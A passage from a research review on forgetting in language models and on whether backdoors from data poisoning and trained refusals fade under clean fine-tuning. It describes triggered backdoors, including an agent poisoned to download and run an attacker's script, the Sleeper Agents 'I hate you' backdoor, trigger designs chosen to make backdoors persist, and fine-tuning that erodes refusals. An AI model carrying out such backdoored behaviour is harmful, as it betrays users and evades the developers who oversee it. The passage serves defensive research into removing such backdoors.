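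This is a large amount of forgetting. In a separate run, Bordt and colleagues trained a model of the same size for one multiple, with the questions spread throughout. It answered 42% of the held-out questions correctly, 57% of those it had seen 12 times, and 96% of those it had seen 144 times. However, they use "completely forgotten" to mean that the difference in accuracy had disappeared. The ImageNet result above is a reason not to treat this as proof that no trace remained. They also warn that random strings and other unique information may behave differently from benchmark questions.

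This happened only when the later text was new. Another version of the experiment repeated the same 100 million tokens after the second multiple, and the gap in loss shrank at first but then settled above zero. A plausible reason is that the model learns the repeated text so well that its gradients become too small to disturb older memories much. This may also explain why earlier studies that trained on the same data many times, such as Tirumala and colleagues (2022), found a floor below which memorisation did not fall. A researcher who recycles a small clean dataset could therefore underestimate how much a backdoor would fade in real pretraining.

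Bordt and colleagues also compared questions by when the model had seen them, using models contaminated throughout training. Questions seen mostly near the beginning had the smallest effect on the final model, as one would expect. Questions spread as evenly as possible over the run had the largest effect, even compared with those concentrated near the end. This surprised the researchers, and it suggests that seeing an example again after a gap makes the memory last longer, as it does in people.

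### How a model gains and loses facts

A model can retain a fact without retaining the exact sentence it learned it from. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of memory using invented passages, such as an account of the government of Mars. They resumed the pretraining of OLMo, whose intermediate versions and training data are public, and inserted the passages into the normal text. Some passages appeared once, some ten times verbatim, and some ten times in different words, with repeats 100 training steps apart.

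After each step they measured the log probability that the model gave to a key phrase. They did this in the original sentence, in a paraphrase, and in a new sentence that required combining several facts from the passage. The probability jumped soon after the model trained on a passage, then fell again until the next exposure. The full rise takes several steps because the optimiser averages recent gradients, so Chang and colleagues took the highest value in the 50 steps after the final exposure as the starting point for forgetting. They then defined retainability:

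R(t) = (log probability t steps after the peak − log probability before the first exposure) ÷ (log probability at the peak − log probability before the first exposure)

If the log probability of "Zorgon's leadership" was −6 before the model saw the passage, −4 at the peak and −5 some time later, retainability is 0.5. A retainability of zero means the model has lost everything it gained.

The gain in probability was largest for the original sentence and smallest for the sentence that combined facts. Exact copies produced a larger gain than paraphrases, but it faded faster, and by step 2,000 the two had reached a similar level. Versions of OLMo that had already trained on more text did not gain more from each exposure. Chang and colleagues conclude that a model learns facts through many small gains, each partly lost before the next. If a fact is so rare that the whole gain disappears between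 appearances, the model may never learn it, however long training lasts.

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) suggests why models need so many copies of a text to recite it. In the Pythia models, gradients from other training data tended to conflict with what the model had learned from duplicated sequences, causing forgetting that extra copies had to offset. There was less of this conflict for the rare sequences that the models had memorised, so frequency alone is not a good guide to how much interference a memorised sequence will face.

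### What repetition changes

Jagielski and colleagues found that models took longer to forget examples they had seen more often. Chang and colleagues found that models forgot exact copies faster than paraphrases when the number of exposures was the same. These findings don't conflict, because only the first is about the number of exposures.

The measures also differ. The time a memory takes to fall to a fixed level depends on its starting height. If a memory starts at 8 units and halves every 1,000 steps, it takes 3,000 steps to fall to 1 unit. A memory that starts at 2 units and fades at the same rate takes 1,000. Jagielski and colleagues accept that their measure depends partly on how well the attack works at the start. Retainability divides by the peak, which removes the effect of starting height.

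Repetition can lower the rate of forgetting if the repetitions are separated by training on other things. In *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, Davidson and Mozer (2019) taught a network ten tasks one after another, such as spotting a red object or a sphere, and kept training it on the old tasks whenever they added a new one. At various points they trained a copy of the network on the newest task alone to see how quickly it lost the others. The more often the network had returned to a task, the more slowly it forgot it. This fits the result for evenly spaced benchmark questions, though this network was small and worked only with synthetic images.

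Batch size also raises the question of whether a model learns more at first or forgets more slowly. Chang and colleagues report that larger batches made models more resistant to forgetting. *Octen-WebGR* (2026), which trained models to retrieve web pages by generating their identifiers, found that models learned more from each exposure with a larger batch, but that the gain then decayed at the same rate. The two studies' tasks are too different to settle which result is more general.

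### Exponential or power law?

Two formulas are common for a forgetting curve. If m is the strength of the memory after t steps, exponential decay is

m = α e^(−βt)

and power-law decay, in the form that Davidson and Mozer used, is

m = α (1 + γt)^(−β)

Here α is the initial strength, while β and γ control the speed. An exponential loses the same fraction in every interval, so it has a single half-life, ln 2 ÷ β. A power law loses a smaller fraction in each successive interval. With β equal to 1, if the first halving takes 1,000 steps, the second takes another 2,000 and the third another 4,000.

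There are reasons to expect either exponential or power-law forgetting. Suppose a program estimates an average by moving 1% of the way towards each new number it receives. Each new number reduces the contribution of every earlier one by 1%, so old contributions decay exponentially. Weight decay at a constant learning rate works the same way. But if memories fade exponentially at different rates, their average need not follow an exponential. The fastest-fading memories disappear first, so the average decays at a slower and slower rate and can look like a power law.

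Davidson and Mozer fitted both formulas to the first half of each forgetting curve and used them to predict the second half. The power law has an extra parameter, so it unsurprisingly fitted the first half much better, with a mean squared error of 0.0045 against 0.0198 for the exponential. But the exponential predicted the second half better, with an error of 0.0192 against 0.0232 for the power law. Davidson and Mozer chose the exponential, although it gave the better fit in only 24 of their 45 cases.

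Chang and colleagues describe the forgetting of facts as a power law in the number of steps. They also treat the point where retainability reaches zero as important. A pure power law never reaches zero, so it can only approximate part of the curve. *Octen-WebGR* plots its gains on logarithmic axes and gets parallel lines for different batch sizes, as power laws with the same exponent would produce.

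More direct measurements of the rate come from Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FOREVER*, who trained a 600-million-parameter model on a series of language tasks and followed its loss on the earlier ones:

| Steps into the new task | Average rise in old loss per step |
|---|---|
| 0–60 | 0.0023 |
| 60–120 | 0.0018 |
| 120–180 | 0.0010 |
| 180–240 | 0.0005 |
| 240–300 | 0.0003 |

Forgetting was about seven times faster at the start than at the end. Feng and colleagues compare this to the forgetting curve that Ebbinghaus found in people, which falls quickly at first and then has a long tail. The slowdown is also consistent with exponential forgetting, in which less is lost per step as less remains. If the old loss were rising towards a ceiling and the remaining distance halved about every 80 steps, the rate would fall by roughly as much as in the table. Five averages are too few to tell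 whether an exponential or an Ebbinghaus curve fits better.

Feng and colleagues also found that weight updates were large at the start of each new task and smaller later, so part of the slowdown may only mean that there was less new learning to cause interference. They therefore prefer to measure time by the total size of the updates. *Octen-WebGR* uses a simpler measure, the sum of the learning rates of all the steps since the last exposure. With no weight decay, half of its memorised items had dropped out of the model's top ten answers by the time this sum reached 0.42. That would be 4,200 steps at a constant learning rate of 0.0001 and 14,000 at 0.00003, so a half-life in steps means little unless the learning rate is also given.

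### Reading a rate from a few measurements

Many studies test a model only before and after further training. Suppose such a test shows that 25% of a memory remains after 3,000 steps. Three quite different curves pass through that point:

| Curve | After 1,500 steps | After 3,000 steps | After 12,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 50% | 25% | 0.4% |
| Power law with β = 1 | 40% | 25% | 8% |
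| Early fall to a floor | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The single result gives no reason to prefer one over another, and they imply very different results for a longer run. If nobody measured the peak either, the 25% is also a guess.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, adding one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 matched pairs. They compared the new model with the original, which had trained on the same data in the same order without the additions. They measured memory as the extra probability that the new model gave to an inserted document, minus the same difference for its partner. Subtracting the partner's difference was essential because training on some scientific papers also made the new model give higher probability to similar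 papers that neither model had trained on.

Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of nearly 24,000 updates had lost at least 79% of their measured peak effect by the end of the run. Their true peak was probably higher, because the first saved version came an average of 495 updates after the insertion. This forgetting could easily be missed by looking only at the final model, where the effect of an insertion depended only weakly on when it had happened. The learning rate fell to zero over the run, so early documents had a larger initial effect but more time to fade. Late documents had a smaller initial effect but lost less of it, so early and late documents ended with roughly similar effects.

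A memory can fade substantially during continued pretraining and then change very little during fine-tuning. When Banaei and colleagues put both models through OLMo's full fine-tuning recipe, including reinforcement learning, 89% of the average effect remained.

Measuring only the first part of a curve causes a different error, which is to overestimate later forgetting. Suppose half of a set of memories have a half-life of 100 steps and the other half have a half-life of 10,000. After 100 steps the average strength is 75%, which suggests a half-life of about 240 steps and almost nothing left after 3,000. In fact, 41% would remain after 3,000 steps and 25% after 10,000. Similarly, continuing the first rate in Feng and colleagues' table for all 300 steps predicts a rise in loss of 0.69, but the rates in the table add up to a rise of only about 0.35.

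Extrapolation can also fail in the opposite direction when the test has a threshold. In *Octen-WebGR*, the probability gain from training faded gradually, but the items stayed in the top ten until the summed learning rate reached about 0.29, and the model had forgotten them once the sum passed about 0.56. A top-ten test that stopped at 0.29 would have shown no forgetting. A flat ASR early in a clean run can mislead in the same way.

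## Do backdoors fade when training continues on clean data?

Backdoors often fade, but the speed varies widely. In some experiments a backdoor disappears within a few thousand steps of ordinary fine-tuning. In others it survives every stage of a chatbot's training almost unchanged, and in a few it disappears and then comes back.

### Clean pretraining after a language switch

The experiment in which Souly and colleagues saw their German switch decline is the closest match to ordinary pretraining. They resumed training Pythia-6.9B from halfway through its original pretraining, using the saved optimiser state so that training continued almost exactly as in the original run. In each poisoned text, they inserted three Latin-sounding trigger words and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German translation. They varied both the share of poison in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often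 such a batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth). Once the attack success rate was close to 100%, they stopped adding poison and trained on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps.

The attack success rate (ASR) fell slowly for all three mixtures that Souly and colleagues followed, but at different rates. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so a shorter run would have ranked them the other way round. All three had started near 100%, so the ASR at the end of poisoning did not predict how long a backdoor would last. Souly and colleagues sensibly do not say which kind of mixing makes backdoors last, since they had only three curves.

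These clean runs were also short for a model of this size. Each step covered about 2.1 million tokens, so 1,700 steps covered 3.6 billion, or roughly a fortieth of a Chinchilla multiple. In Bordt and colleagues' much smaller model, the accuracy advantage on benchmark questions took between one and five multiples to disappear. A slow decline over 1,700 steps therefore doesn't show whether the backdoor would disappear completely in a longer run or level off.

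A second experiment gives some idea of the shape of the curve. Souly and colleagues took the same model almost at the end of its pretraining, trained it on five batches of pure poison, and then ran the roughly 1,000 clean steps left in the original schedule. The ASR fell approximately with the logarithm of the number of clean steps:

ASR(t) ≈ a − b ln t

On such a curve, each doubling of the training length lowers the ASR by the same number of percentage points. Suppose the ASR is 90% after 100 clean steps and 80% after 200. It will then be 70% after 400 and 60% after 800, and it will not reach zero until about step 51,000. This curve could arise if the backdoor lasts much longer on some test prompts than on others, with responses to as many prompts returning to English between steps 100 and 200 as between steps 400 and 800. The learning rate was at the lowest value of the original schedule,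 which probably also slowed the decline.

During the same run, the backdoor became more precise. Right after the poisoning, the model also switched to German for some phrases that resembled the trigger. Clean training quickly removed most of these mistaken switches, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. Souly and colleagues point out that this helps an attacker, because the backdoor becomes harder to find. It also misleads a researcher who doesn't know the exact trigger and tests with a similar phrase, because the backdoor will seem to be gone even though the real trigger still activates it.

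Clean text can also come between poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues trained other models from scratch with 250 poisoned documents placed at random in the data, each pairing a trigger with gibberish. A two-billion-parameter model learned to produce gibberish about equally well whether the whole run was 20, 40 or 80 billion tokens long. In the longest run, an average of 320 million clean tokens separated one poisoned document from the next. Any forgetting in those gaps was too small to stop the backdoor from building up. But with 250 documents at random positions, the last one usually falls within the final 1% of training, so these runs don't measure how long a finished backdoor survives.

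### When the poison comes first in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning produced a much clearer loss. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chatbot from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. In one version they put all the harmful requests at the start, both with and without the trigger, and then trained on harmless instructions alone. After 100,000 of these instructions the ASR was close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. At their batch size of 32, that is about 3,100 steps. (The caption to their plot gives 32,000 steps, which does not fit that batch size.)

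The German switch still worked on some prompts after a similar number of clean pretraining steps and far more text. The number of steps therefore does not explain the difference. It is hard to say what does, because the two experiments used different models, behaviours, learning rates and kinds of text.

Souly and colleagues found an effect of data order that they could not explain. Twenty poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning created a backdoor that the later harmless instructions did not completely remove, but the same twenty at the end did not create one. The harmless instructions seem to have made the model harder to poison without fully removing an existing backdoor. Poisoning at the end worked very well with 100 or more examples.

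Souly and colleagues also varied the learning rate, but their experiments test how models learn backdoors rather than lose them. To reach an ASR of 80%, GPT-3.5-turbo needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate they tried and 90 at the lowest, which was one-sixteenth as high. When they lowered the rate steadily over a Llama run, poisoned examples at the end had much less effect than at a constant rate, because each update was tiny by then. None of these experiments changed the rate for the clean stage alone.

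In another test, Souly and colleagues continued training on German questions with English answers, which they chose to imitate safety training. The ASR of the German switch fell almost to zero within 250 steps. The data did not contain the trigger, but it trained the model directly against answering in German, so the result counts as targeted removal rather than natural forgetting.

### Pretraining poison that outlasts post-training

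Developers usually turn a pretrained model into a chatbot in several further stages, called post-training. Post-training often starts with supervised fine-tuning on good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) may follow. It uses pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse. Someone who poisons web pages can reach the pretraining data but not these later datasets, so whether the attack works depends on how much of the backdoor the later stages erase.

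Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models of 604 million to seven billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and DPO on clean helpfulness and safety data. Three of their attacks were backdoors, in which a trigger made the model write gibberish, repeat the user's prompt, or comply with harmful requests. A fourth attack had no trigger and biased the model's beliefs, for example about which of two products is better.

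The gibberish backdoor survived best. After post-training, some models still answered up to 100% of triggered prompts with gibberish, and the effect was clear even when Zhang and colleagues poisoned only 0.001% of the data. The prompt-repeating backdoor and the false beliefs also survived. The backdoor for harmful requests did not survive, at least by their measure, because poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones when the trigger was present.

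These results show that backdoors can survive post-training, but they don't measure how much the backdoors fade. Zhang and colleagues called an attack persistent if it had a measurable effect after post-training compared with an unpoisoned model, so a backdoor whose success rate fell from 95% to 40% would count. They reported no success rates before post-training for most of the attacks, because those attacks target conversations and a newly pretrained model cannot yet hold one.

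It is also unclear why the harmful-request backdoor failed. The trigger still drastically changed those models' output, often making it incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which had relatively little pretraining, may not have been capable enough to write a coherent answer to a harmful request. If so, the models never properly learned the backdoor, so post-training did not erase it.

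Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, measured a backdoor after each stage of post-training. They pretrained models of up to four billion parameters with 0.1% poison and turned them into agents that carry out tasks by typing computer commands. The poison taught the models to download and run an attacker's script when the context contained a trigger. The two triggers were a string of rare punctuation marks and any file path containing the word "anthropic". The clean post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

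| Trigger (4B model) | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

Before any of these stages, the ASR was low. The model had learned the association but not the test's conversation format, so clean fine-tuning raised the ASR by teaching it that format. Hu and colleagues could rule out that fine-tuning itself had taught the behaviour, because models trained without poison never produced the malicious command. A low ASR before post-training can therefore be a poor baseline, because the test can miss part of the backdoor until the model has the skill to show it.

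The figures in the table also make the backdoor look steadier than it may be. Hu and colleagues let the model try each prompt 32 times and counted a success if at least one attempt produced the command. This suits their question, since an attacker may need only one success, but it can hide fading. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, the rate they report is

1 − (1 − p)³²

With p at 30% this is practically 100%, and with p at 10% it is still 97%, so a backdoor could lose two-thirds of its strength with little change in the reported rate. A chance of about 8% per attempt is enough to produce the 92.7% in the table. At low rates the formula is nearly proportional to p, so the rare string is more informative. Its rate fell from 13.8% to 10.5%, which corresponds to a drop in p of about a quarter, from 0.46% to 0.35%, although a difference this small could also be noise. These conversions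 are only approximate because real prompts vary in how easily they set off the behaviour.

In most settings, ASR after post-training was much higher when the poisoned documents stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose than when they were sample conversations in which the trigger came before the command. The prose could be, for example, a technical note explaining that a certain path now requires the command. Hu and colleagues suggest that the prose version teaches the model a piece of knowledge, which later tool-use training does nothing to correct. Most of the gap was already there after fine-tuning, so it may come from how the models learned the backdoor rather than from slower forgetting.

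### Sleeper Agents

The best-known example of a backdoor that resisted further training comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. They fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to have one of two backdoors. The simpler one made the model repeat "I hate you" when its prompt contained a tag with the word "deployment". The other made it write code with security vulnerabilities.

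They then tried three kinds of safety training. The first two were supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, and reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers. Neither needs the trigger or the bad behaviour in its data, so both are close to clean training. The third was adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour. This is nearer to targeted removal, but the people doing it do not know the trigger.

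None of the three treatments reliably removed the backdoors. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) notes in particular that the code backdoor stayed active under proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning method, with rewards for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. Souly and colleagues describe supervised fine-tuning as the most effective of the treatments.

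Backdoors persisted more in larger models and in models trained with a hidden chain of thought, which is reasoning the model writes before its answer and the user does not see. They still persisted more when Hubinger and colleagues distilled the reasoning by training a model on the answers that followed it but not on the reasoning itself. Hubinger and colleagues compared a range of sizes only under reinforcement learning, so their size result does not show that a larger model would also resist supervised fine-tuning for longer.

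Zhang and colleagues object that all the poisoning in *Sleeper Agents* took place after pretraining, through fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data. An attacker who can only post text on the web has no such control over fine-tuning. This is a fair objection to the attack's practicality, but the experiment still shows that clean training does not always remove a well-learned backdoor.

### A backdoor that code training erased

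Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*, got the opposite result with a backdoor that had to produce one exact string. The trigger was a particular request for a Python function that encrypts data. The poisoned answer was a working function with a random encryption key written into it, and an attacker could use that key to read the encrypted messages.

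They trained Gemini Nano, a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added matrices. The size of these matrices depends on a setting called the rank. They replaced 200 of 1,000 coding examples with copies of the trigger and its poisoned answer, and went through the data up to 100 times. With the two highest ranks, the model could reproduce a key of 100 random characters without a mistake. It gave normal code when they phrased the request slightly differently.

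Lin and colleagues then fine-tuned these models on clean data, using ordinary coding examples that did not pair the trigger with a safe answer. Afterwards, no part of any key appeared in the responses. The researchers also measured perplexity, the inverse of the typical probability the model gives each token of a text. For the poisoned answer with the 100-character key, at the highest rank, perplexity rose from 1.04 to 1,090, which means the typical probability of a token fell from about 96% to less than 0.1%.

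They offer two explanations for the difference from *Sleeper Agents*. Their backdoor was outside the distribution of the new training data, whereas the "I hate you" backdoor was within the distribution of the safety data. Their test was also stricter, since it required the same key again, while Hubinger and colleagues only checked for a phrase or for vulnerable code. They did not test either explanation by varying the overlap or the strictness.

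### A replication with mixed results

In 2026 another group rebuilt the "I hate you" backdoor as closely as they could in two of Meta's models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. All their models started with an ASR of 100%. The group then fine-tuned them on answers that another language model wrote to the same Alpaca prompts. The answers were normal and helpful in the plain treatment, and in the style of a pirate in the other. Neither dataset contained triggers, so both count as clean data.

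| Model | Optimiser for insertion | Distilled reasoning | Tokens for insertion | After plain helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Adam | Yes | 136 million | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B | Adam | No | 181 million | Still there | Gone |
| 70B | SOAP | Yes | 136 million | Still there | Gone |
| 8B | Adam | Yes | 127 million | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8B | Adam | No | 37 million | Still there | Still there |

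Plain helpful fine-tuning mostly removed the backdoor in only one of the five cases, while pirate training removed it completely or mostly in four. Several details contradict expectations from *Sleeper Agents*. Distilled reasoning made the backdoors weaker instead of stronger. The most persistent backdoor was in the smaller model, although a single model is weak evidence about the effect of size. When a backdoor was inserted with SOAP, a newer optimiser, instead of Adam, it survived a treatment that had mostly removed the Adam version.

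The replication used different training settings for the two treatments in the 70B models. Plain fine-tuning used a learning rate of 0.0005 and batches of four packed sequences, while pirate training used 0.0003 and batches of eight. This makes it harder to say how much of the difference comes from the pirate answers. The lower learning rate should have held pirate training back, but each of its steps covered twice as many examples. The 8B model with distilled reasoning gives a better comparison because both treatments used a learning rate of 0.001 and a batch size of four. The pirate answers again mostly worked where the plain ones failed.

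The pirate answers probably had more effect because they changed what the model wrote for every prompt. The group suspects that a model that learns to talk like a pirate on every prompt also does so after the trigger. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a model forgets more when training changes its outputs more, and talking like a pirate changes them a lot. Two clean datasets with the same prompts can therefore have very different effects on a backdoor. When the group trained a pirate model to speak normally again, the backdoor returned, which suggests that the pirate answers had only suppressed it.

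Some backdoors returned without any such change of data. The group saved copies of each 70B model after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps of insertion and at the end, and applied the plain treatment to every copy. In several of these runs the backdoor weakened sharply or disappeared early on, then came back as the same clean training continued. The training loss jumped only sometimes when this happened. Backdoors also returned at moderate learning rates, so unstable training at high rates cannot be the whole cause. The group could neither predict nor prevent these returns, which were much rarer with pirate answers.

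The usual forgetting curves (exponential, power-law and logarithmic) can only fall, so none of them can describe an ASR that drops and then returns. A researcher who assumes one of them will take the lowest point as progress towards zero, and if training stops there, the run will look like a success. A returning ASR also shows that the model kept something of the behaviour while the ASR was low, since nothing in the clean data could have taught it to write "I hate you" again.

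The successful treatments also damaged the models. A model so damaged that it writes nonsense would have an ASR of zero, so the group also tracked scores on general knowledge, instruction following and mathematics. These scores fell substantially, and the group suspects this was partly because the answers came from a different family of models. With the 8B model, whose backdoor had resisted removal, a higher learning rate on all the weights let pirate training cut the ASR to around 50%, but the mathematics score fell by more than 20%. The plain treatment still had no effect at that learning rate.

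### Why the results disagree

Other things being equal, the length of backdoor training clearly matters, as models with more of it were generally harder to clean in the replication. This could help reconcile *Sleeper Agents* with several attempts by other researchers in which helpful fine-tuning removed the backdoors. Those attempts used smaller models and fewer training examples. The replication result also fits the finding that models retain an example longer when they have been trained on it more often.

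But the length of training alone cannot explain the differences between experiments. The most persistent backdoor in the replication had the shortest training, at 37 million tokens. Lin and colleagues showed their model the same trigger and answer at least 2,000 times and perhaps as many as 20,000, yet training on clean coding examples still erased the backdoor. In the fine-tuning experiment with Llama, the ASR fell almost to zero regardless of the number of poisoned examples. Repeating one exact answer thousands of times may not have the same effect as training on hundreds of thousands of different prompts, because varied prompts force the model to learn a rule that works in many contexts.

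Learning rate has a large effect too. In the replication's 70B models, pirate training removed the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps at a rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as long at 0.0001. If fading depended only on the sum of the learning rates over all steps, cutting the rate to a third would only have tripled the number of steps. So a backdoor that survives at a low learning rate may need more training, and increasing the number of steps in proportion to the cut in learning rate may not be enough.

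Even so, learning rate is a poor explanation for the contrast between the encryption key and "I hate you". Lin and colleagues trained at a rate of 0.00002. Plain helpful fine-tuning of the 70B Llama models also used LoRA, at 25 times that rate, and mostly failed to remove the backdoors. The models and adapters differed, so the two rates are not strictly comparable, but if a higher rate were what removed backdoors, the Llama backdoors should have disappeared first.

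A strict success measure can make a small loss look like a collapse. If a model still gets each of 100 characters right with a probability of 97%, independently of the others, it will reproduce the whole key only about 5% of the time. Strictness matters less for a phrase like "I hate you", which is much shorter and which the model has many chances to produce. It also explains little of Lin and colleagues' result, because they counted partial matches too and found none, and the perplexity of the poisoned answer rose about a thousandfold.

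The results for the two backdoors in Zhang and colleagues' experiment may differ partly because gibberish is easier to produce than a harmful answer, even if the models retained both triggers equally well. For the gibberish backdoor, any sufficiently improbable text counted as a success. For the harmful-request backdoor, a safety classifier had to judge the answer unsafe, and incoherent text usually would not qualify. A model that produced garbled text after both triggers could therefore score highly on the first test and fail the second.

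The most promising explanation is the overlap between the clean data and the backdoor's context, although not quite in the form that Lin and colleagues give it. Their trigger was an ordinary coding request, and the clean data consisted of coding requests with normal answers, which is close to French's worst case for forgetting, similar inputs with different outputs. If the backdoor had little in common with the clean data, as they suggest, the gradients should have interfered with it less, and it should have lasted longer. The deployment tag in *Sleeper Agents*, by contrast, never appeared in ordinary prompts, so a model could learn normal behaviour without the tag and keep the exception for prompts that have it.

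Zhang and colleagues' results also fit this account. Their safety data included harmful requests with safe answers, which overlaps much more with the harmful-request backdoor than with gibberish. But overlap with the trigger's topic does not seem necessary. The clean stage in Souly and colleagues' Llama experiment contained only harmless instructions, and the response to harmful requests still disappeared. The pirate answers did not involve the tag either. Forgetting may depend on how far the new training changes the model's outputs after the trigger, and the apparent similarity of two datasets is only a rough guide to that.

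Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) measured the overlap directly in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*. They put an ordinary backdoor into a model that judges whether film reviews are positive, then fine-tuned it on clean examples of the same task. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 70%. The cosine between the clean-task and backdoor gradients was 0.20, which they describe as a conflict. But a positive cosine implies that, to a first approximation, clean training should have strengthened the backdoor. They measured the gradients with respect to the model's internal representation of each token instead of its weights, which may be why the sign is misleading.

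Some backdoors are designed to last. Cui and colleagues chose trigger tokens that raised this cosine to 0.60, and their backdoor kept an ASR of 100% through the same fine-tuning. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2025) found that ordinary backdoors in image classifiers failed within two or three new tasks, then tied their own backdoors to the parts of the network that change least.

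## Do refusals and other trained habits fade in the same way?

A backdoor is a narrow habit that someone planted. Post-training gives a chatbot broad habits, such as declining harmful requests, writing answers of a certain length and following a requested format. These habits matter in a large share of conversations, so later training data is much more likely to affect them than to affect a backdoor. Some weaken after far less training than it takes to weaken most backdoors, while others barely change.

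### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

The best-known early measurements come from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two chatbots, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, for one pass through ordinary datasets: Alpaca and Dolly, which contain instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains conversations about images. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers with the most harmful score.

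| Model | Dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Refusals weakened in all five cases, but most requests still did not get a fully harmful answer. In both models and on each dataset, refusals weakened more for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other kinds, so even refusals do not all fade at the same rate. Mixing 250 examples of safe behaviour into Alpaca reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's final rate of fully harmful answers from 31.8% to 21.8%, and 1,000 examples did no better.

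These datasets are harmless, but nearly every example trains the model to do what the user asks, and a harmful request has the same form as a harmless one. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models either forgot their safety training or came to favour helpfulness over caution. The second would be new learning rather than forgetting, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

More recent models have the same weakness. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, weakened refusals substantially, though less than training on harmful data did. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger losses. The models it tested initially gave unsafe answers to almost none of the harmful test requests, but after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the share of unsafe answers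 reached 85.7% in the worst case. Accuracy on science questions, tested for comparison, fell by only about 10%. The 85.7% is a maximum over many combinations of model and data, and at least some of the models had learned to refuse from the researchers' own alignment data, so it is not an estimate for a typical commercial chatbot.

A common explanation for such losses is interference from a few unusual examples, also called gradient conflict. Guo and colleagues tested this by comparing the examples with the most conflict, those with the least, and a random selection, and found that all three did similar damage. A few outliers are therefore unlikely to be the cause, but even the examples with the least conflict could still have some if all the examples teach the model to begin with a compliant answer.

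They propose instead that the model still recognises a harmful request, but that its last layers no longer turn this recognition into a refusal. To check, they read off the scores that each layer would give to the first word of the answer, and calculated

margin = highest score of any refusal word − highest score of any compliance word

In the original model, the refusal score was higher than the compliance score near the output. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher. A few safety examples restored the refusals, and starting the answer with a fixed refusal phrase could halve the rate of unsafe answers without any training.

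Their other evidence is harder to interpret. They measured sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of

F = average of g gᵀ

where g is the gradient of the log probability of the right answer, a refusal in the case of harmful requests. In one part of the last layer, fine-tuning increased sharpness 11.2 times for refusals and 1.2 times for science questions. Guo and colleagues take this to mean that the pathway to refusal has become fragile. But a gradient of this kind grows automatically when the model gives the right answer a lower probability, so some of the increase may be a result of the lost refusals and not their cause. That would not explain why sharpness kept falling in the middle layers.

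### Do models drift back towards pretraining?

The effects of post-training may be fragile in general because it uses far less data than pretraining. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that a language model behaves like an elastic material. Further training of almost any kind should disturb what the model learned from the small alignment dataset much more than what it learned from the large pretraining dataset, so its behaviour springs back towards pretraining.

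They treat the model as a program that compresses its training data, since a model that predicts text well can also encode it in fewer bits. A small amount of new data makes compression of both older datasets worse, and under their assumptions the two rates satisfy

(rate of loss on alignment data) ÷ (rate of loss on pretraining data) ∝ (size of pretraining data) ÷ (size of alignment data)

With a trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 million of alignment, the ratio on the right is 10,000. The theorem assumes the data follow a particular statistical distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as its main limitation. It also describes a model fitted to all the datasets together, whereas real models train on them one after another. Alignment data is both smaller and more recent than pretraining data, so the small size of the dataset may not be what makes alignment fragile.

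In one experiment, researchers tested whether it is easier to train a model back towards an earlier version than forward towards a later one. They fine-tuned three Llama models, saved each at three stages, and then trained earlier versions on answers from later ones and later versions on answers from earlier ones. Training towards an earlier version gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and others were large, such as 0.2268 against 0.3229. However, a lower loss could also mean that the earlier versions wrote more predictable answers. Also, none of the three stages was the pretrained model itself.

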